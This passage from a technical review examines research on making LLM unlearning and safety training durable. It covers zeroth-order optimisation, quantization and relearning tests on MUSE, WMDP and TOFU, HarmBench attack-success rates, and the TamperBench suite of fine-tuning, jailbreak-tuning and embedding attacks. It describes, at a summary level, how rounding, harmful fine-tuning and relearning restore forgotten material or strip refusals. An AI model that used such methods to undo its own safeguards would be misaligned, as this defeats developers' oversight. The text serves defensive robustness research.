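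The units make a much bigger difference. In a model with d weights, a perturbation of length r corresponds to a smoothing scale of σ = r/√d per weight. For seven billion weights, r = 0.001 gives a σ of about 0.00000001, whereas Gaussian noise with σ = 0.001 has a length of about 84. By Sarkar and colleagues' rough threshold, smoothing has almost no effect if σ is well below 1/√d, or equivalently if r is well below 1.

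Lang and colleagues do not report the noise scale (σ) for ZO training or for randomised smoothing (RS), so it is unclear how much smoothing the ZO runs applied or whether the two methods used the same σ.

### Rounding a model that has forgotten Harry Potter

The most detailed results come from MUSE-Books. The starting model has seven billion weights and was trained on the Harry Potter novels. Unlearning should remove the novels but keep knowledge from related fan-wiki pages.

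MUSE measures verbatim recall by giving the model the start of a passage and comparing its continuation with the original text. For knowledge recall, it compares the model's answers to questions about the novels with the correct answers. It measures retained knowledge the same way, with questions about the fan-wiki pages. All three scores measure word overlap on a scale from 0 to 100.

The table shows results with NPO before and after 4-bit quantization. The last column gives accuracy on the common-sense test HellaSwag, where guessing scores 25. The scores for a model that never trained on the novels come from *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024).

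| Model | Verbatim recall | Knowledge recall | Retained knowledge | HellaSwag |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Before unlearning | 99.8 → 85.3 | 59.4 → 36.8 | 66.9 → 50.5 | 50.0 |
| Never trained on the novels | 14.3 → 13.6 | 28.9 → 24.1 | 74.5 → 62.0 | – |
| Adam | 0 → 48.5 | 0 → 34.8 | 53.7 → 51.0 | 31.0 |
| RS | 0 → 34.5 | 0 → 23.4 | 54.6 → 49.9 | 31.1 |
| SAM | 0 → 30.0 | 0 → 22.5 | 35.2 → 46.0 | 29.7 |
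| signAdam | 0 → 30.7 | 0 → 25.8 | 35.9 → 52.5 | 33.2 |
| signSGD | 0 → 15.6 | 0 → 20.6 | 44.5 → 42.0 | 35.8 |
| ZO | 20.7 → 16.2 | 23.9 → 16.4 | 36.6 → 21.1 | 44.7 |
| Hybrid | 0 → 0 | 0 → 0 | 54.8 → 38.5 | 28.4 |

Lang and colleagues label the second figure for knowledge recall and retained knowledge "with attack", which almost certainly means quantization rather than relearning. The figures for the model before unlearning are identical to the 4-bit results that Zhang, Wang and colleagues published for the same model, and relearning the novels would not reduce a model's knowledge of them from 59.4 to 36.8. Lang and colleagues also write that quantization reduced the hybrid's retained knowledge about as much as the original model's, which matches the drops of 16.3 and 16.4 points in the table.

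After unlearning with Adam, the model appears to have forgotten the text completely, but quantization restores about half of the verbatim recall. RS and SAM reduce this recovery, signSGD and ZO reduce it further, and the hybrid eliminates it.

The ranking of optimisers depends on the unlearning loss and the data. Lang and colleagues also used GradDiff, which combines gradient ascent on the forget data with ordinary training on the retain data. With GradDiff on MUSE-Books, verbatim recall after rounding was 60.5 for Adam, 11.5 for ZO and 0.6 for RS. On MUSE's news articles, signAdam had lower verbatim recall after rounding than ZO with both losses (14.4 against 17.3 with NPO, and 11.8 against 16.7 with GradDiff). ZO's advantage was more consistent for knowledge recall, where ZO scored lower than every first-order method in all four comparisons.

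### Relearning on MUSE, WMDP and TOFU

To test relearning, Lang and colleagues fine-tuned the unlearned MUSE models on forget data for 100 steps. They show the results only in plots. ZO ended with the lowest verbatim and knowledge recall under both unlearning losses, and RS did best among the first-order methods. signSGD and signAdam, which had done well under quantization, only occasionally improved on Adam, so resistance to quantization did not reliably carry over to relearning.

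The hybrid also beat Adam and SAM, whether the relearning data came from the forget set or the retain set. SAM trains directly against a damaging weight change, so beating both is a stronger result than beating Adam alone.

They unlearned Zephyr-7B on WMDP's biology questions with NPO and with RMU, then fine-tuned the unlearned models on 40 forget examples for several epochs. ZO looked worse than the other optimisers before this relearning but better afterwards, and in longer runs it overtook even the hybrid. The hybrid kept more of its forgetting than Adam, signAdam and SAM did. Fine-tuning on 40 examples is a small attack compared with the long relearning test in which Xiao and colleagues largely reversed NPO.

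TOFU is a benchmark of questions about invented authors. Lang and colleagues trained Llama-2-7B on all the questions and then used NPO to make it unlearn a tenth of them. The table shows the average probability the model gives to the correct answers about the forgotten authors, the word overlap between its own answers and the correct ones, and a combined score for the knowledge it should keep.

| Measure | Before unlearning | Trained without the forgotten authors | Adam | ZO | Hybrid |
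|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Probability of forgotten answers | 99.0 | 14.8 | 0.0 | 30.4 | 0.0 |
| Word overlap | 99.8 | 39.9 | 0.0 | 41.7 | 1.8 |
| Utility | 63.2 | 61.3 | 53.2 | 50.3 | 61.5 |

During relearning, both measures of forgotten material stayed lower with ZO and the hybrid than with Adam. The hybrid also kept about as much utility as a model never trained on the forgotten authors. This is the best evidence that a model can forget durably without losing much ability, although the utility score covers mostly factual questions.

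### Does smoothing explain the results?

RS is the closest available check on the smoothing explanation. On MUSE-Books with NPO, RS improved on Adam but recovered more than ZO (verbatim recall of 34.5 against 16.2). This would be strong evidence against the smoothing explanation if the noise scales matched, but Lang and colleagues report neither scale, so RS may have used too little noise or too much. With GradDiff, RS had lower verbatim recall than ZO but much higher knowledge recall (27.4 against 4.0).

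signSGD is harder to reconcile with the smoothing explanation. It did slightly better than ZO on verbatim recall after rounding with NPO (15.6 against 16.2), even though it never measures the loss at perturbed weights. So a method can resist 4-bit rounding without smoothing. The relearning results fit the smoothing explanation better, since RS helped there and the sign methods mostly did not.

Rounding reduced the ZO models' retained knowledge by 42% with NPO and 59% with GradDiff on MUSE-Books, compared with 25% for the original model. On the news articles, it fell by 30% and 36%, compared with 13%. This suggests that ZO training did not find a flat region of the retain loss, although it smooths that loss too. The ZO models' knowledge of the forgotten material fell by 31% to 57% in the same tests. Rounding seems to have damaged these models' knowledge in general, which also keeps recall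 of the forgotten material low.

Lang and colleagues offer a different kind of evidence that ZO training is distinctive. They take two unlearned models with weights x₁ and x₂ and test the models on the straight line between them,

αx₁ + (1 − α)x₂,

for α between 0 and 1. If the scores stay about the same all the way along, the two models have linear mode connectivity, which suggests that they lie in the same basin of the loss. The signSGD and signAdam models are connected to Adam's in this way, but the ZO model is not. Lang and colleagues conclude that ZO training reached a separate basin.

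A change in scores along the line isn't enough to support that conclusion. With NPO on MUSE-Books, verbatim recall is 0 for Adam and 20.7 for ZO, so the score has to change somewhere between them. A higher loss in the middle than at both ends would be stronger evidence of two basins. It still wouldn't show that the ZO basin is flatter, because ZO training may have moved the weights further from where they started, which also makes a barrier between the two models more likely. Measuring the trace and the largest curvature at both points would test flatness directly.

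### Weight changes too large to round away

Quantization can undo unlearning for a simpler reason. Zhang, Wang and colleagues, who discovered the problem, suggested that unlearning changes the weights so little that the original and unlearned models round to nearly the same values. In their tests on MUSE, models trained with unlearning methods that included a utility safeguard kept an average of 21% of the targeted knowledge before quantization and 83% after 4-bit quantization. Rounding to 8 bits had little effect.

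In the format they analyse, the gap between neighbouring values is

Δ = (largest weight in the block) / 2^(N−1),

where N is the number of bits. If the largest weight is 0.06, the gap is 0.0075 at 4 bits and 0.00047 at 8 bits. A weight changes its rounded value only if it crosses a boundary between two values. If the weights are spread evenly between boundaries, a change of 0.0001 moves about 1.3% of them to a new value at 4 bits and about 21% at 8 bits. *QUAIL* (2026) and *Quantization-Robust LLM Unlearning via Low-Rank Adaptation* (2026) explain the failure in the same way, and the latter notes that updates from NPO are typically smaller than the 4-bit gap.

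ZO training may therefore resist rounding because it changes the weights more. On MUSE, Lang and colleagues searched learning rates from 0.000005 to 0.00001 for the first-order methods and from 0.00001 to 0.00005 for ZO and the hybrid. They trained ZO and the hybrid for up to 1,000 steps. On MUSE-Books, they trained the first-order methods for a single pass through the data.

In the WMDP experiments with NPO, the first-order methods took 150 steps and ZO and the hybrid took 400, with the same ranges of learning rates as on MUSE. If AdaZO rescales its steps as Adam does, multiplying the learning rate by the number of steps gives a rough limit on how far a weight can move. This limit is between 0.00075 and 0.0015 for Adam and between 0.004 and 0.02 for ZO, so ZO's is 2.7 to 27 times as large.

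Most of that movement would be random, because a ZO step is almost entirely perpendicular to the gradient. At a learning rate of 0.00005, 1,000 independent steps would typically move a weight by 0.0016. In the example above, that would change the 4-bit value of about a sixth of the weights. A weight could move further if successive steps tended to push it in the same direction.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues tested larger weight changes without ZO steps. Their method, SURE, raises the learning rate to between 0.00005 and 0.0002 and updates only the parts of the model with the largest gradients on the forget data. Applied to a version of NPO that also trains on the retain data, SURE reduced verbatim recall on MUSE-Books after 4-bit rounding from 66.0 to 0. Retained knowledge after rounding was 43.2, compared with 38.5 for the hybrid. Knowledge recall was 24.4, close to that of a model not trained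 on the novels. A first-order optimiser with a higher learning rate can therefore match the hybrid's most striking result. However, SURE is very sensitive to its settings and sometimes seriously damages the model. With one unlearning loss, the model's score on a test of factual questions fell to zero.

Several other methods resist rounding by making larger changes to fewer weights. *Forgetting Only What Matters* (2026) concentrates unlearning in a few layers and finds that this moves more of the changed weights across a 4-bit boundary than updating the whole model does. *LLM Unlearning via Neural Activation Redirection* (2025) heavily changes one type of weight matrix. After 4-bit quantization, Llama-2-7B recovered a little of the forgotten material, Gemma-7B recovered none, and Qwen2-7B forgot more. *GROM* (2026) also withstands low-bit rounding. Like ZO training, it needs no backpropagation,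 but it computes the change to each edited layer in one direct calculation, so its durability does not come from training on a smoothed loss.

However, the size of the weight changes probably does not by itself determine whether unlearning survives rounding. In the example above, only 1.3% of the weights take a new 4-bit value, but each of those moves by the full 0.0075, so the average change over all the weights is still 0.0001. Rounding turns a small change to every weight into a large change to a few, which does not necessarily cancel its effect. Whether the model still forgets depends partly on how the loss responds to these few large changes, and therefore on its curvature.

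Wang, Deng and colleagues (2026) argue in *Quantization-Robust Unlearning through the Lens of Retain-Forget Loss Landscapes Interaction* that curvature is the main cause. In a case study on MUSE's news articles, they plotted the losses around an unlearned model along two random directions, and the forget loss rose much faster than the retain loss. To fix this, they simulate rounding during first-order training, but only in the weight rows where the forget loss is sharp relative to the retain loss. With NPO and training on the retain data, this method reduced verbatim recall after 4-bit rounding from 33.2 to 21.8.

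SURE reached 21.1 in the same test, so this result does not show which explanation is better. The remedy also updates only a few layers, as SURE does, and trains against the same rounding rule that is later used to quantize the model. A more informative experiment would run Adam until it had moved the weights as far as ZO did, then quantize both models. If the ZO model still forgot more, the size of the weight change alone could not explain its advantage.

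Neither explanation fully covers relearning. A larger weight change may take longer to reverse, but an attacker can keep training. Xiao and colleagues suggest that relearning succeeds because unlearning mostly alters the dominant components of a model's internal representations, which fine-tuning restores more easily than the minor ones. ZO steps are mostly random and might disturb more of the minor components, but nobody seems to have checked.

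### Durable forgetting or general damage?

The natural target for unlearning is the score of a model that never trained on the Harry Potter novels, not zero. Such a model still scores 14.3 for verbatim recall and 28.9 for knowledge recall, because it can guess some of the words. By that standard, ZO's scores of 20.7 and 23.9 look fairly reasonable, while Adam and the hybrid have suppressed far more than the model learned from the novels. Zhang, Wang and colleagues warn that a zero can be misleading. In their tests, gradient ascent without a retain loss scored zero even after quantization because the model had lost all its utility.

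The hybrid did not break down to that extent, since it kept 54.8 points of retained knowledge. But on MUSE-Books with NPO, its accuracy fell from 50.0 to 28.4 on HellaSwag, which is close to guessing, and from 37.3 to 23.5 on ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions. The retained-knowledge score can stay high despite such losses because training includes the fan-wiki material it tests. Adam did nearly as badly, with 31.0 on HellaSwag and 27.3 on ARC-Challenge, so the ZO steps probably did not cause most of the damage. Even so, the hybrid model with the perfect record on the novels had lost most of its measured common-sense ability.

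ZO alone did better on these general tests, scoring 44.7 on HellaSwag and 35.5 on ARC-Challenge. But its score on retained knowledge close to the forgotten material fell from 66.9 to 36.6 during unlearning, then to 21.1 after rounding. Because ZO steps are mostly random, some of the forgetting may also be indiscriminate damage to recently learned facts. A control run with random steps of the same length would show how much of the forgetting is due to this damage.

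Lang and colleagues argue that optimisers which use less information do not necessarily harm general ability, which they measure by averaging scores on HellaSwag, ARC-Challenge and TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common falsehoods. With NPO, ZO scored above Adam on MUSE-Books (32.9 against 27.2) and WMDP (41.1 against 33.1), and slightly below it on the news articles (37.0 against 38.8). But with RMU on WMDP, ZO scored well below Adam (41.5 against 53.4). Some of the published averages for GradDiff do not match the individual scores, so those comparisons are less reliable.

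The hybrid's results on the news articles are less dramatic than those on the novels but easier to trust. With NPO, the hybrid's verbatim recall was 8.9 before rounding and 8.4 after, while Adam's rose from 0.9 to 34.0. The hybrid's HellaSwag accuracy was 49.7, not far below Adam's 52.4 or the original model's 56.2. With GradDiff, the hybrid was less durable. Rounding raised its verbatim recall from 9.2 to 19.0 and its knowledge recall from 25.7 to 40.0.

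Lang and colleagues acknowledge that they left out some optimisers, such as Muon and Shampoo, and that further study is needed to tell whether using less information improves robustness in general. They also did not test safety alignment, but Liu, Wu and colleagues later applied ZO steps to it.

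## Llama-3 and Qwen2: ten zeroth-order steps after safety training

The unlearning experiments test safety behaviour only indirectly, because a model that has forgotten the Harry Potter novels is not refusing anything. Liu, Wu and colleagues tested safety training itself. They used ordinary gradients to train two chat models to refuse harmful requests, added ten ZO steps, and counted how many harmful requests the models answered after their weights were rounded or had noise added. After 4-bit rounding, Llama-3 answered 7 to 16 fewer of 300 harmful requests with the ZO steps than without them, depending on the measure. The ZO steps made almost no difference under random weight noise, which smoothing should protect against most directly.

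### A short second stage

The experiment used Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Qwen2-7B-Instruct, which their developers had already trained to refuse harmful requests. The first stage was 100 steps of SGD on 800 examples from a safety dataset called CB-Safety. The second was ten two-point ZO steps on the same dataset, with σ between 0.0001 and 0.003. All the ZO steps came last, whereas the hybrid method for unlearning alternates between the two kinds of step. Liu, Wu and colleagues expected ZO training to be too slow to teach refusals by itself, so they used it only to refine a model that already refused.

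They also tried a version that updates only a few layers. To choose them, they added Gaussian noise to one layer at a time and recorded how much the safety loss rose, then did the same with rounding. A layer's score is the rise from noise plus a constant times the rise from rounding. The ZO steps perturb and update only the highest-scoring layers, so the smoothing covers only those layers. They were layers 24, 12, 31 and 29 in Llama-3 and layers 12, 19 and 11 in Qwen2.

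The ZO stage is cheap. It took 152 seconds, compared with 1,147 for the SGD stage, and about a third of the memory.

### How fragile the refusals were to begin with

The test prompts come from *HarmBench* (Mazeika, Phan and colleagues, 2024), a collection of harmful requests. It includes 400 text prompts, of which 100 ask for copyrighted material and need a separate detection method. Liu, Wu and colleagues used the other 300.

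They scored the replies in three ways. A classifier made for HarmBench judges whether the reply does what was requested. Llama Guard 3, a safety model from Meta, labels replies as safe or unsafe. The third and crudest measure counts an attack as successful unless the reply opens with a standard refusal phrase. Rounding both the weights and the activations of Qwen2 to 4 bits (W4A4), for example, raised its perplexity from 7.6 to 3,232. Perplexity is the exponential of the average loss per token on ordinary text, so this model could no longer write coherent text. It neither refused nor helped, so the refusal-phrase measure gave it an ASR of 100% and the HarmBench classifier gave it 0%.

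Before any extra training, rounding only the weights of Llama-3 to 4 bits (W4A16) raised its ASR on the HarmBench classifier from 10.7% to 21.0%. Adding "level 2" noise to the weights instead raised it to 16.7%. Liu, Wu and colleagues do not give the unit of these levels. A standard deviation of 2 would far exceed the weights, which are typically a few hundredths in size, so the unit may be thousandths. Level 2 would then mean noise of 0.002 per weight, which is within the range of σ used in training.

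The damage to text prediction closely follows the formula (ρ²/2) Tr H, whatever unit the levels are in. The average loss on ordinary text (the logarithm of perplexity) rises by 0.230 at level 1, 0.517 at level 1.5 and 0.918 at level 2. Under the formula, the last two increases should be 2.25 and 4 times the first, and they are 2.24 and 3.99 times.

Rounding Llama-3's weights to 4 bits (W4A16) raised the loss by 0.087, about as much as weight noise at level 0.6. Yet it raised ASR more than noise at level 1 did on all three measures, so rounding hurt Llama-3's refusals more than its effect on ordinary text would suggest. It did not hurt Qwen2's refusals, as ASR on the HarmBench classifier fell from 29.7% to 27.7%.

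Kaya (2026), in *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?*, compared 4-bit versions of small chat models with versions whose weights had random errors of the same size. The 4-bit version of Llama-3.2-3B had a jailbreak compliance rate 10.3 percentage points lower than the original's, while random errors lowered the rate by an average of 1.1 points. Reversing the sign of the 4-bit version's rounding errors appeared to reverse the effect. Rounding can evidently shift refusals in a particular direction when random noise of the same size does not, so a method that protects against noise may not protect against rounding.

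### What the ten steps changed

The table shows ASR in per cent for Llama-3, with ZO steps on all layers. Each cell gives the results from the HarmBench classifier, Llama Guard and the refusal-phrase measure, in that order. Activation noise is Gaussian noise added to the network's intermediate values, with its size given as a fraction of their standard deviation.

| Change to the model | Original | After 100 SGD steps | After 10 more ZO steps |
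|---|---:|---:|---:|
| None | 10.7 / 8.3 / 13.3 | 6.7 / 5.7 / 7.3 | 6.7 / 5.7 / 7.3 |
| W4A16 | 21.0 / 18.3 / 22.8 | 9.0 / 8.3 / 13.7 | 6.7 / 5.7 / 8.3 |
| W4A4 | 25.7 / 37.0 / 41.3 | 14.7 / 25.0 / 31.7 | 14.0 / 19.7 / 33.3 |
| Weight noise, level 2 | 16.7 / 22.3 / 28.3 | 12.0 / 10.7 / 14.7 | 12.0 / 10.7 / 14.7 |
| Weight noise, level 3 | – | 11.3 / 38.0 / 32.3 | 11.0 / 38.0 / 32.0 |
| Activation noise, 0.05 | 14.2 / 12.0 / 16.5 | 8.9 / 7.4 / 8.9 | 7.9 / 6.6 / 8.2 |
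| Activation noise, 0.08 | 20.3 / 19.3 / 23.7 | 15.3 / 14.2 / 16.7 | 14.4 / 13.2 / 15.7 |
| Activation noise, 0.10 | 25.7 / 37.3 / 31.5 | 21.1 / 26.0 / 26.4 | 19.7 / 25.1 / 24.9 |
| Activation noise, 0.12 | 23.3 / 62.7 / 56.0 | 20.8 / 59.2 / 44.0 | 19.7 / 56.7 / 41.4 |

ZO's best result is under W4A16. Rounding raised ASR by about 10 points on each measure in the original model, and by 2.3 to 6.3 points after the SGD stage. After the ZO stage, it raised the refusal-phrase figure by one point and left the other two unchanged. Much of the improvement came from the SGD stage.

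Weight noise is the most direct test of smoothing, and the ZO steps did not help. At level 2, all three figures are the same before and after the steps. At levels 1 and 3, none falls by more than about a third of a point. Liu, Wu and colleagues probably used the same noise draws for both models, since the perplexities under noise agree to within 0.002. If so, the test could have revealed even a small improvement.

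The results for activation noise look more encouraging, because ASR fell in all twelve comparisons, by 0.7 to 2.6 points. However, the three measures score the same replies, so there are at most four independent comparisons. If ASR were equally likely to rise or fall in each, it would fall in all four one time in sixteen.

On Qwen2, the SGD stage cut ASR on the HarmBench classifier from 29.7% to 11.0%, and the ZO stage again left it unchanged. Under W4A16, the ZO steps lowered the three figures from 8.7%, 8.3% and 11.7% to 7.7%, 7.7% and 10.0%, a difference of two to five prompts. Under weight noise, some figures rose and others fell, by about half a point at most. The ZO steps helped most under activation noise of 0.15, where they lowered the figures by 1.7 to 3.2 points, but at 0.10 two of the three measures got slightly worse.

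Liu, Wu and colleagues also trained Llama-3 for 110 SGD steps to check whether any ten extra steps would have helped. In their plot of ASR averaged over the three measures, this model has a higher average ASR than the one with ten ZO steps under every kind of change. This rules out extra training alone as the explanation. But under weight noise at level 2, the ZO model scores exactly the same as the 100-step model, so any advantage over the 110-step model there must come from the last ten SGD steps making that model worse. The control also cannot show that smoothing caused the improvement under rounding. Showing that would again require runs with randomised smoothing and with random steps.

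### Seven prompts out of 300

Under W4A16, successful attacks on the 300 prompts fall from 27 to 20 on the HarmBench classifier. If the two counts came from separate samples of prompts, this fall of 2.3 percentage points would be about one standard error (2.2 points). On the same assumption, the fall on Llama Guard, from 25 to 17, would be 1.3 standard errors, and only the fall on the refusal-phrase measure, from 41 to 25, would reach two.

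Both models answered the same prompts, so a paired test, which uses only the prompts whose verdict changed, would be more sensitive. If b prompts became safe and c became unsafe, the net change is b − c, with a standard error of about √(b + c) if the ZO steps had no real effect. A net change of seven exceeds two standard errors only if no more than about 12 verdicts changed, while a net change of 16 does so with up to 64. Liu, Wu and colleagues do not report how many verdicts changed. In Kaya's study, converting three chat models to 8-bit changed between 3% and 10% of verdicts, which would be 9 to 30 on 300 prompts, without significantly shifting the overall rate. The refusal-phrase result would probably remain significant in a paired test, but the other two might not.

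A paired test would still show only that these two rounded models differ, and another ZO run might give a different result. Kaya's six random weight errors were the same size as real 4-bit rounding error, yet they changed Llama-3.2-3B's compliance by between −7.3 and +6.5 points. That model originally complied with 45% of the prompts, so more of its replies were probably close to the boundary between complying and refusing than in the safety-trained Llama-3. Even so, a single run is weak evidence for a change of two to five points.

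For Llama-3, Liu, Wu and colleagues also applied the ZO steps to layers chosen by two pruning scores, SNIP and WANDA, which are normally used to find weights a network can do without. These extra runs are something close to repeats of the experiment. The table gives the number of successful attacks out of 300 under W4A16.

| Version of Llama-3 | HarmBench classifier | Llama Guard | Refusal phrase |
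|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 100 SGD steps | 27 | 25 | 41 |
| + ZO on all layers | 20 | 17 | 25 |
| + ZO on layers sensitive to noise and rounding | 27 | 22 | 30 |
| + ZO on layers chosen by SNIP | 34 | 28 | 38 |
| + ZO on layers chosen by WANDA | 41 | 36 | 48 |

On the HarmBench classifier, one ZO version improved on SGD by seven prompts, one matched it, and two were worse, by seven and fourteen. The averages over the four versions are 30.5, 25.8 and 35.3, so only the crudest measure improves on average. Liu, Wu and colleagues take the differences as evidence that choosing the right layers matters. That is possible, but WANDA's selection, layers 28 to 31, includes two of the four sensitive layers, and ZO steps on all layers did better than steps on either set. The differences could also arise if ZO steps change the rounded model more or less at random.

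Picking the best of several settings may have added to the apparent gain. For ZO on all layers, the paper lists 20 combinations of settings (four learning rates and five values of σ) but doesn't explain how Liu, Wu and colleagues chose among them. Suppose they picked the best result on the test prompts, and chance gave the counts a standard deviation of four prompts. The lowest count from 20 runs would then be seven or eight prompts below the average, even if the ZO steps had no effect.

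For the version with sensitive layers, the main table and a fuller one in the appendix give the same results under rounding but different results under noise. Under weight noise at level 2, the refusal-phrase ASR is 15.6% in one table and 17.3% in the other, both above the 14.7% measured before the ZO steps. Under activation noise of 0.08, the HarmBench figure is 13.7% in the main table and 13.0% in the appendix, while the Llama Guard figure is 12.4% in the main table and 13.7% in the appendix. At 0.10, the HarmBench figure is 19.9% in one table and 20.3% in the other.

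The ZO steps may not account for all of this version's difference from the SGD model. The three versions that update selected layers have perplexities between 9.4227 and 9.4229, compared with 9.4069 for the SGD model. They updated different layers, so the rise they share probably has a cause other than the ZO steps, possibly the conversion to bfloat16, which the paper lists only for layer-selected training. Under weight noise at level 2, all three also have an ASR of 10.7% on the HarmBench classifier, compared with 12.0% for the SGD model. Testing an SGD model stored in bfloat16 would show whether the ZO steps contributed to that improvement.

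The Qwen2 tables have a more serious discrepancy. Weight noise at level 2 gives a perplexity of 22.5 in the table for ZO on all layers and 12.4 in the table for selected layers. Since the perplexities without noise match, "level 2" almost certainly means a different amount of noise in each table.

### How far ten steps moved the weights

ZO steps on all layers changed Llama-3's perplexity from 9.4069 to 9.4067. One might expect such a small change from the theory. At a point where the ordinary gradient is zero, the average ZO step is

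−η · (σ²/2) ∇Tr H,

and for σ = 0.001 the factor σ²/2 is only 0.0000005. But the gradient on a batch of a few examples is not zero even when the gradient on the whole dataset is, so each step also has a random part that is normally much longer. The unchanged perplexity suggests that the random part was tiny too.

The noise results give a rough estimate of how little the ZO steps changed the weights. Weight noise at level 1 raises the average loss on ordinary text by about 0.21, and this increase scales with the square of the noise level. The ZO steps changed that loss by about 0.00002. If they moved the weights in mostly random directions, the typical change per weight was about a hundredth of level 1, or 0.00001 if the levels are in thousandths.

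This is hard to reconcile with the reported learning rates, which range from 0.005 to 0.012. A two-point step changes a typical weight by η times the slope along u, and that slope is typically about as large as the norm of the gradient. With η = 0.01 and a norm of 1, a single step would change each weight by about 0.01, enough to ruin the model. An earlier study, *Differentially Private Zeroth-Order Methods for Scalable Large Language Model Fine-tuning* (Liu, Lou and colleagues, 2024), used learning rates of around 0.000001 on OPT models and took 6,000 to 11,000 steps. The algorithm printed in the safety paper would make the steps even larger, because it also multiplies each Gaussian step by the number of weights it updates. The code must have scaled the steps differently, and the effective σ may also differ from the reported one.

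If the estimate of 0.00001 per weight is right, smoothing could have had almost no effect. Over eight billion weights, the total distance moved is about 0.9. Each of the ten steps uses a single random direction, so the part of the movement that follows the average update is at most about √(10/d) of the total, where d is the number of weights. This is a distance of about 0.00003, too short to move the model noticeably towards a flatter region, which would explain why the results under weight noise stayed the same.

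Even after such a small movement, two almost identical models can differ much more once they are rounded. In the earlier example of a 4-bit format, changing every weight by 0.00001 would give about 0.13% of them, or roughly 11 million, a new 4-bit value. Each of those weights would move by 0.0075, and together they would shift the rounded model by about 25. The versions with selected layers fit this pattern, since their perplexities differ by at most 0.0002 before W4A16 rounding and by up to 0.014 after it. This could explain why ASR changed under rounding but not under weight noise, and why it went up in some versions and down in others.

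### What the theorems prove

The paper supports the method with two theorems. It measures fragility as the gap F(x) − f(x) between the smoothed loss F and the original loss f. One theorem states that a single ZO step, if small enough, reduces this gap on average when it starts from a point where the gradient of f is exactly zero.

For the proof, let h limit how fast the gradient changes, and let g be the two-point estimator. One step of size η changes the average smoothed loss by at most

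−η‖∇F‖² + (hη²/2) E‖g‖².

The original loss could fall too, which would widen the gap. But with a zero gradient, it can fall on average by at most (hη²/2) E‖g‖². The gap therefore changes by at most

−η‖∇F‖² + hη² E‖g‖²,

which is negative if η is below ‖∇F‖²/(h E‖g‖²).

The trained model probably did not start from such a point. If each SGD step used eight examples, as the settings suggest, 100 steps went through the 800 examples only once. Away from a zero gradient, a ZO step can make the gap wider. Write p for the gradient of the gap, which is roughly (σ²/2) ∇Tr H. For small η, the average change in the gap is

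−η(‖p‖² + p·∇f).

If the loss falls most steeply towards sharper weights, p·∇f is negative. The gap then widens whenever |p·∇f| exceeds ‖p‖².

The theorem also requires a very small step size η. An estimate g from one random direction u has the form c·u, where c is the measured slope. Its average has a length of at most √E[c²], while its mean squared length is about d · E[c²], where d is the number of weights. So E‖g‖² is at least about d‖∇F‖², and η must be below about 1/(hd), where h is the largest curvature. With eight billion weights and η = 0.005, no curvature could exceed 0.000000025. If the noise levels are in thousandths, the perplexity figures imply an average curvature of about 0.00005 on ordinary text. The safety loss is a different function, but there is no reason to expect it to be thousands of times flatter.

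The other theorem concerns how many steps ZO training needs to reach a low smoothed loss. It relies on a bound of 64dσ²L⁴ for the variance of the estimator, where L is the steepest slope of the loss. This bound cannot be right. If the loss is multiplied by 10, the variance grows by a factor of 100, but L⁴ grows by 10,000. A linear loss with slope L gives a direct counterexample. For directions of length 1, with the estimator scaled by d to give the correct average, the variance is

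(d − 1)L²

for every σ. With L = 1 and σ = 0.001, the bound is about 16,000 times too small. For losses that are not linear, the variance tends to (d − 1)‖∇f‖² as σ goes to zero, while the bound tends to zero.

The bound comes from the paper by Liu, Lou and colleagues, whose proof contains a mistake. The proof shows that the loss at the perturbed weights has variance at most 4σ²L². The estimator divides the difference between two such losses by 2σ, so σ² should cancel and leave about 4dL². The proof ends with 64dσ²L⁴ instead. The usual bound for this estimator is 16√(2π)dL², which does not contain σ. *Gradient-Free Methods for Deterministic and Stochastic Nonsmooth Nonconvex Optimization* (2022) derives it, and *An Algorithm with Optimal Dimension-Dependence for Zero-Order Nonsmooth Nonconvex Stochastic Optimization* (2023) uses it.

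The error mainly affects the theorem about the number of steps. The theorem implies that, with a small enough σ, ZO training could take steps as large as those of FO training and finish equally fast, which contradicts the known slowdown from training without gradients. With a correct bound, ZO training would be slower than the theorem claims. That strengthens the case for using SGD first, but the stated step sizes no longer have a proof.

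The theorem about a single step uses the same bound but is easy to repair. When the gradient is zero, moving the weights by a distance σ changes the loss by at most hσ²/2. For directions of length 1, the estimate therefore has length at most dhσ/2 and mean squared length at most d²h²σ²/4, which does go to zero with σ. A small enough step therefore still narrows the gap, unless the smoothed gradient is also zero.

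Even after this repair, the theorem covers only Gaussian noise, whereas the clearest improvement in the experiments came under rounding. Neither theorem covers weight changes chosen to do damage. *Revisiting Robustness for LLM Safety Alignment via Selective Geometry Control* also attributes fragile safety training partly to optimisation, but its method, ShaPO, trains for the worst case and targets unfamiliar inputs and unreliable preference data rather than removal attacks.

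Liu, Wu and colleagues did not fine-tune their models on harmful requests or harmless data after the ZO steps. Because the weights moved so little, there is little reason to expect much resistance to fine-tuning. Harmful fine-tuning removed Qwen2.5-7B's refusals by moving its weights a distance of 0.071, over 2,000 times the 0.00003 that smoothing may have moved Llama-3's.

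## TamperBench: measuring whether safety survives fine-tuning attacks

Fine-tuning can remove a model's refusals with very little data. In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (2023), Qi, Zeng and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-3.5 on ten harmful examples, and the share of harmful requests it answered rose from 1.8% to 88.8%. Researchers have since proposed dozens of defences but have mostly tested them in different ways. *TAMPERBENCH* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) tests every model against the same attacks. It cites a review that found defenders often report resistance to thousands of fine-tuning steps, while outside testers have confirmed several hundred at best. A ZO-trained model would have to do well on a test like TamperBench before a developer could expect its refusals to last after release.

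### Nine attacks and forty attempts at each

TamperBench covers 21 models with up to eight billion weights, from the Llama, Qwen and Mistral families. Some are base models, which have had only pretraining, and others have also been trained to follow instructions. Five of the 21 are versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct that other researchers had hardened against tampering. TamperBench runs nine attacks of four types on each model.

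| Type of attack | Number | What determines the change | Similarity to random noise |
|---|---:|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on harmless data | 2 | A task unrelated to refusals | Some |
| Fine-tuning on harmful data | 3 | Harmful answers | Very little |
| Jailbreak-tuning, which combines harmful fine-tuning with a jailbreak | 3 | Harmful answers | Very little |
| Embedding attack | 1 | A search for internal values that produce harmful answers | None, and the weights stay the same |

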